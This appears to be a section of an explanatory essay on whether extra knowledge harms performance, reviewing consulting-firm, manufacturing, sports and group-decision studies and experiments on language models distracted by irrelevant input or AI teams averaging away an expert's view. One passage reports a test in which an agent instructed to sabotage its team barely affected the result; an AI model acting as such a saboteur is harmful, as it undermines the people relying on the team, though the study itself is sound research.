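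Documents could still improve a proposal indirectly by saving the team time to spend on other parts of the work. But one extra point of time saved raised quality by only 0.15 points. A one-point improvement in the documents therefore raised quality by about 0.05 points through the time it saved.

Centra's managers had expected documents to improve quality and impress clients as well as save time, so that the firm could spend less on personal advice. They let the researchers study the firm partly to get evidence of these benefits. Haas told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, that managers often believe databases can replace advice from colleagues. Team leaders at Centra held similar views, so their survey answers are less likely to have simply repeated their beliefs.

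The 2007 study has some of the same weaknesses as the first. The same leaders rated both the inputs and the results at one point in time, and leaders who were happier with the firm's knowledge programmes also reported saving more time. Haas and Hansen controlled for satisfaction but acknowledge that database logs and clients' opinions would have been better measures.

The two studies are partly consistent. Consulting was booming, and Centra's teams competed mainly on the quality of their proposals, not on price, so saving time would do little to help them win. Advice from experienced colleagues could improve the proposal and help convince the client, which would matter more when the client had many firms to choose from.

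In the later results, teams that used more documents saved more time, according to their leaders. Time spent searching is therefore probably not the main reason why document use was associated with losing bids, although it could still have been a problem for some experienced teams. The remaining explanations are that documents made proposals too similar to rivals' proposals, or that teams relied on old work that didn't suit the client.

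Even so, the 2007 study better explains why documents might fail to help than why they might do harm. Teams that used more documents didn't produce clearly worse proposals, at least in their leaders' opinion. But the leaders compared each proposal with others from Centra, while the client compared it with those of competing firms, so a proposal could be among Centra's best and still look much like a competitor's.

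## Whether extra knowledge harms performance in general

Centra was one consulting firm during a boom, so its lost bids could be a special case. Researchers have looked for similar harm in project teams, research departments, manufacturers, sports teams and AI systems. In most of the data on people and firms, extra knowledge or skill helps, though each addition often helps less than the last. Harm occurs under narrower conditions, and several well-known claims of it rely on a statistical method that can show a decline where there is none.

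### Project teams short of time

Haas (2006), in *Knowledge Gathering, Team Capabilities, and Project Performance in Challenging Work Environments*, found that extra knowledge could harm performance in a second organisation, which Knowledge at Wharton describes as a financial institution. She surveyed 485 members of project teams and used independent ratings of the quality of their 96 projects. Gathering more knowledge was associated with better projects when teams had spare time, experience of the organisation and the authority to make their own decisions, and with worse projects when they lacked these.

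Teams without spare time may download many documents without checking them, or consult only close colleagues who answer quickly. People who know the organisation can better judge which advice applies there. A team that makes its own decisions can turn down advice from colleagues pursuing their own aims.

Suppose a team gathers ten documents. Five are useful and save five hours each, but relying on any of the other five wastes ten hours. A careful team spends an hour checking each document and relies on only a tenth of the bad ones, so on average it saves a net ten hours. A hurried team spends 15 minutes on each and relies on half of the bad ones, so on average it loses a net 2.5 hours.

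The two studies seem to disagree about experience because they measured different kinds. At Centra, where documents did more harm to experienced teams, Haas and Hansen measured experience with the subject of the proposal. People who know the subject have less to learn from a document. Haas measured experience of the organisation, which makes people better at judging a document.

Haas (2010) later proposed that autonomy and outside knowledge work best together because the benefits of each offset the risks of the other. A team that makes its own decisions without seeking outside knowledge could easily miss something that others in the organisation know.

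### Firms with too many sources

Companies also get ideas from customers, suppliers, universities and competitors. Laursen and Salter (2006), in *Open for Innovation*, used a survey of 2,707 British manufacturers to find out whether a firm can use too many of these sources. The survey listed 16, and the average firm used about seven, but only one heavily. The main outcome was the share of sales from products that were new to the world, which averaged 2.8 per cent. Most firms had no such products.

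Laursen and Salter fitted a curve in which firms' performance peaks at about 11 sources of knowledge and then declines. For sources that firms used heavily, the peak is at about three. They suggest that managers have limited attention, so a firm with too many ideas chooses badly among them, gets some at the wrong time and takes few of them seriously.

The decline might come only from the shape of the fitted curve. Laursen and Salter's model uses a parabola, which has to turn somewhere. Suppose a firm scores 0, 4, 7, 9, 10, 10 and 10 with zero to six advisers. No extra adviser lowers the score, but the parabola that best fits these numbers peaks at about 4.8 advisers and then falls.

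Laursen and Salter checked for this by grouping the firms by how many outside sources they used. Firms with 15 or 16 sources did slightly better than firms with 9 to 14, although the difference could easily be chance. The only clear difference was that firms with no outside sources did much worse. They concluded that extra sources bring decreasing returns, and found no negative returns. Firms that relied heavily on nine or more sources tended to do worse, but this was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Few firms can have relied heavily on that many, since the average was about one.

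Even the fitted curve shows little harm. Its coefficients imply that a firm with all 16 sources does about as well as one with seven, and far better than one with none.

Some later work drops the caution. *Learning from openness* cites Laursen and Salter as finding that returns eventually become negative, and mentions a similar result for Finnish manufacturers. Vahter (2014), in *Openness and innovation performance*, reports the same rise and fall for both large and small Irish factories surveyed between 1994 and 2008. Repeated surveys are better evidence than a single one, but researchers still need to check separately whether the fall in the curve is real.

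Laursen and Salter also found that firms with high research spending relative to sales gained less from outside sources. They had predicted the reverse, because a firm with its own researchers should understand outside ideas better. They suggest that technical staff resist ideas from elsewhere, or that inside and outside ideas compete for attention. Such firms may also have less to learn, like the experienced teams at Centra.

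### Too many stars?

A team can also add knowledge by recruiting people who have it. In *Too Many Cooks Spoil the Broth* (2011), Boris Groysberg, Jeffrey Polzer and Hillary Anger Elfenbein studied how star analysts affected Wall Street research departments. According to strategy+business' *The Diminishing Returns of All-star Teams*, they used a magazine's rankings of more than 6,000 analysts from 1996 to 2001 and a survey of 3,000 clients. The stars were the analysts on the magazine's annual list.

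Clients' ratings of departments rose with the share of stars until stars made up 44.6 per cent of the analysts at prestigious firms, or 70 per cent at less prestigious ones, and then fell. Groysberg and his co-authors think that stars began to compete for status and stopped sharing information.

These thresholds also come from a fitted curve. The analysis controlled for individual performance, so it is better evidence about status than about knowledge. Clients may expect more from a department full of famous analysts and rate it more harshly.

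Swaab, Schaerer and colleagues (2014) made a similar claim about sport in *The Too-Much-Talent Effect*. They predicted that too many top players would harm teams in football and basketball, where players have to coordinate closely, but not in baseball, where they contribute more independently. Their results matched the prediction.

For football, they used 415 records of national teams from two World Cup qualifying periods. They measured talent by the share of players contracted to the world's highest-earning clubs. This share correlated at 0.73 with the team's points in the world rankings, so talent clearly helped on the whole. Their coefficients without control variables put the peak of the curve at about 60 per cent top players. But the average team had only 7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so very few teams could have been beyond the peak.

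The basketball result came from ten seasons of the NBA, the American professional league. Gula, Vaci and colleagues (2021) disputed it in *Never Too Much* because they considered the parabola an inappropriate test. Its preprint describes a test that fits two straight lines instead, one for teams with less talent and one for teams with more. Talent counts as harmful only if the second line clearly slopes down. Gula and colleagues applied this test to the same ten seasons and to a larger set of 64 seasons, and concluded that more talent never became a handicap.

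Long, Graf and Bilalić (2024) examined football clubs in seven top European leagues over 42 seasons in *Never Too Much*. They found neither harm nor diminishing returns from additional talent.

The evidence for a too-much-talent effect in sport is therefore weak. However, clubs choose players who fit together, and a club with enough strikers will usually buy a defender. So we can learn little from these results about a team that keeps adding skills it already has.

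### Facts that only one member knows

Groups can also do badly because they make too little use of what their members know. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student body president, one of whom was clearly the best on the full information. When every member had all the information, 83 per cent of groups chose that candidate. In other groups, each member received only some of the information about the best candidate's strengths, although together the members had all of it. Only about 18 per cent of those groups chose the best candidate.

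Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Suppose candidate A has eight strengths and candidate B has four. All four members know B's strengths, but each knows only two of A's, with no overlap between members. Before the discussion, everyone prefers B because they know of four strengths for B and only two for A.

Talking doesn't necessarily correct this. Suppose each member has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know. Four people know each of B's strengths, so each strength has a 76 per cent chance of being mentioned. Only one person knows each of A's, so each of those has a 30 per cent chance. On average the discussion covers about three of B's strengths and 2.4 of A's, which still favours B.

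In 2009 Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Leslie DeChurch combined 72 studies of information sharing, covering 4,795 groups. Groups that shared more information performed better, with a correlation of about 0.4. Sharing facts that only some members knew was more strongly related to performance than general openness was. But groups shared less when their members knew different things, which is when they had the most to gain from sharing.

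This is compatible with the result at Centra. In a hidden-profile experiment, the facts are true and relevant, someone in the group already knows them, and mentioning one takes seconds, whereas Centra's consultants had to spend time finding and adapting documents. Sharing what a team already knows is therefore a much safer way to add knowledge than collecting material from outside.

### Surplus text in an AI model's input

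Haas and Hansen couldn't rule out that teams searched more because they were in trouble. Experiments with language models avoid this problem because a researcher can give a model the same question with and without extra text. The model also doesn't have to search for the text or lose time it needs for other work, so a lower score with the extra text means that the model failed to ignore it.

In 2025 Yufeng Du and colleagues tested five models on mathematics, question answering and programming. Performance fell by 14 to 85 per cent as the input got longer, even when the models could still retrieve all the relevant information. Replacing the irrelevant text with blank space didn't prevent the decline, so some of the harm comes from length alone.

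Kelly Hong and colleagues at Chroma, a database company, tested 18 models in the same year, including versions of GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. In one test, the models answered questions about past conversations. They did better with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens, than with the full record of about 113,000 tokens. In another test, accuracy fell when the researchers added even one passage that was on topic but didn't answer the question.

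Meghana Rajeev and colleagues found in 2025 that adding one irrelevant sentence, about how much cats sleep, to a maths problem more than doubled a model's chance of getting it wrong. They had searched for sentences that misled models, so an ordinary irrelevant remark would probably do less harm. If the error rate is low to begin with, doubling it also leaves most answers right.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at ignoring extra text. But the experiments show that extra material can harm performance even when reading it takes no effort. An integrated mind that already held all of Centra's documents would still have to keep the irrelevant ones from affecting its answer.

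### AI teams that dilute their expert

Extra opinions can have the same effect as extra text. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI teams make good use of a member who knows more than the others. In most experiments, four agents discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted.

Two of the tasks were exercises that psychologists use with human groups. The agents ranked 15 objects by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. Each team was made up of copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini or a mixture of both, and one agent in the team received the official experts' information. The teams' rankings had 79 per cent more error than that agent's own ranking on the Moon task and 56 per cent more on the yacht task. Telling the teams which agent was the expert didn't help, and the figures were then 82 and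 59 per cent.

The third task was a hidden profile about candidates for student body president. When each agent knew something different, the teams had 66 per cent more error than the expert baseline. The excess fell to 17 per cent, which isn't clearly different from zero, when the researchers told the teams who knew what. Most of the problem on this task therefore seems to have been finding the expertise, although Pappu and colleagues conclude that AI teams mainly fail at using it.

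In the transcripts, agents often proposed a compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's. On the Moon task, one expert explained why a portable heater should stay low on the list, and another agent suggested moving it up to eighth place anyway. Teams that compromised more did worse. This is partly true by definition. The expert had information from the official answer, so moving away from its ranking usually added error.

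Compromise also explains why larger teams did worse. Suppose the expert is right about an object and everyone else is wrong by four places in the same direction. Averaging their views would make a team of two wrong by two places, a team of four by three, and a team of eight by three and a half. In the experiments, the gap between the team and its expert also grew as teams went from two to four to eight agents.

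The same habit of compromise protected teams from sabotage. When one agent had the worst possible ranking and instructions to harm the team, the result hardly changed. Pappu and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from training models to be agreeable, but they haven't compared these models with versions that lacked this training.

They also gave teams of different models 100 problems from each of five benchmarks. The teams came from a pool that ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5:

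| Benchmark | Best single model | Team | Team with a hint about the expert | At least one agent right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

The paper's largest reported loss, 41.1 per cent, is the relative difference between the 28 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam and the 47.5 per cent in the last column. The abstract presents it as occurring even when teams know who the expert is, but it applies to teams without the hint. With the hint, the loss was about 24 per cent.

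No single agent scored 47.5 per cent. A team would reach that score only if it picked the right answer whenever at least one agent had it, and some of those answers may be lucky guesses. If four agents guess independently on a question with four options, at least one of them is right 68 per cent of the time.

It is fairer to compare the teams with the best single model. Teams without the hint came within two percentage points of that model on four benchmarks, but scored about ten points lower on MATH-500. Teams with the hint beat it on four of the five. But a user couldn't supply this hint, because the researchers chose the expert for each question by checking which agents had answered it correctly. The evidence suggests that someone who already knows which model is best gains little from adding weaker models, and sometimes gets worse results.

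### When extra knowledge does harm

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a perfectly rational person never does worse, on average, by looking at free information before deciding. Extra knowledge can therefore do harm only if it isn't free or if people use it badly. Four conditions affect how likely such harm is.

People who know the subject gain less from each new document, which may be why experienced teams at Centra and research-intensive manufacturers benefited less from outside knowledge. But people also need some knowledge to recognise what is useful, and experience of the organisation seems to have helped Haas's project teams do this. Extra knowledge is probably riskiest for people who already know the content but can't easily judge the source.

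Lack of time makes searching and checking harder. It mattered in Haas's study and may have mattered for some teams at Centra. But it can't explain the results with language models, which had enough time to read everything and still did worse.

Telling good material from bad is the most general of the four difficulties. Hurried teams don't check their documents, managers with too many ideas can't give each one enough attention, and AI agents average an expert's view with weaker ones. When good material is easy to tell from bad, as in hidden-profile experiments, sharing more information usually helps.

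Only some kinds of work require originality. That requirement could explain why documents did more harm at Centra when a team had more rivals. Laursen and Salter found a milder version of this pattern. Using many kinds of source helped firms both to develop products that were new to the world and to improve existing ones, but it helped less with the new products. Relying heavily on a few sources helped with new products but had no clear effect on improvements. Originality doesn't matter when solving a maths problem, so a team can copy a correct solution without losing anything, if it can tell that the solution is correct.
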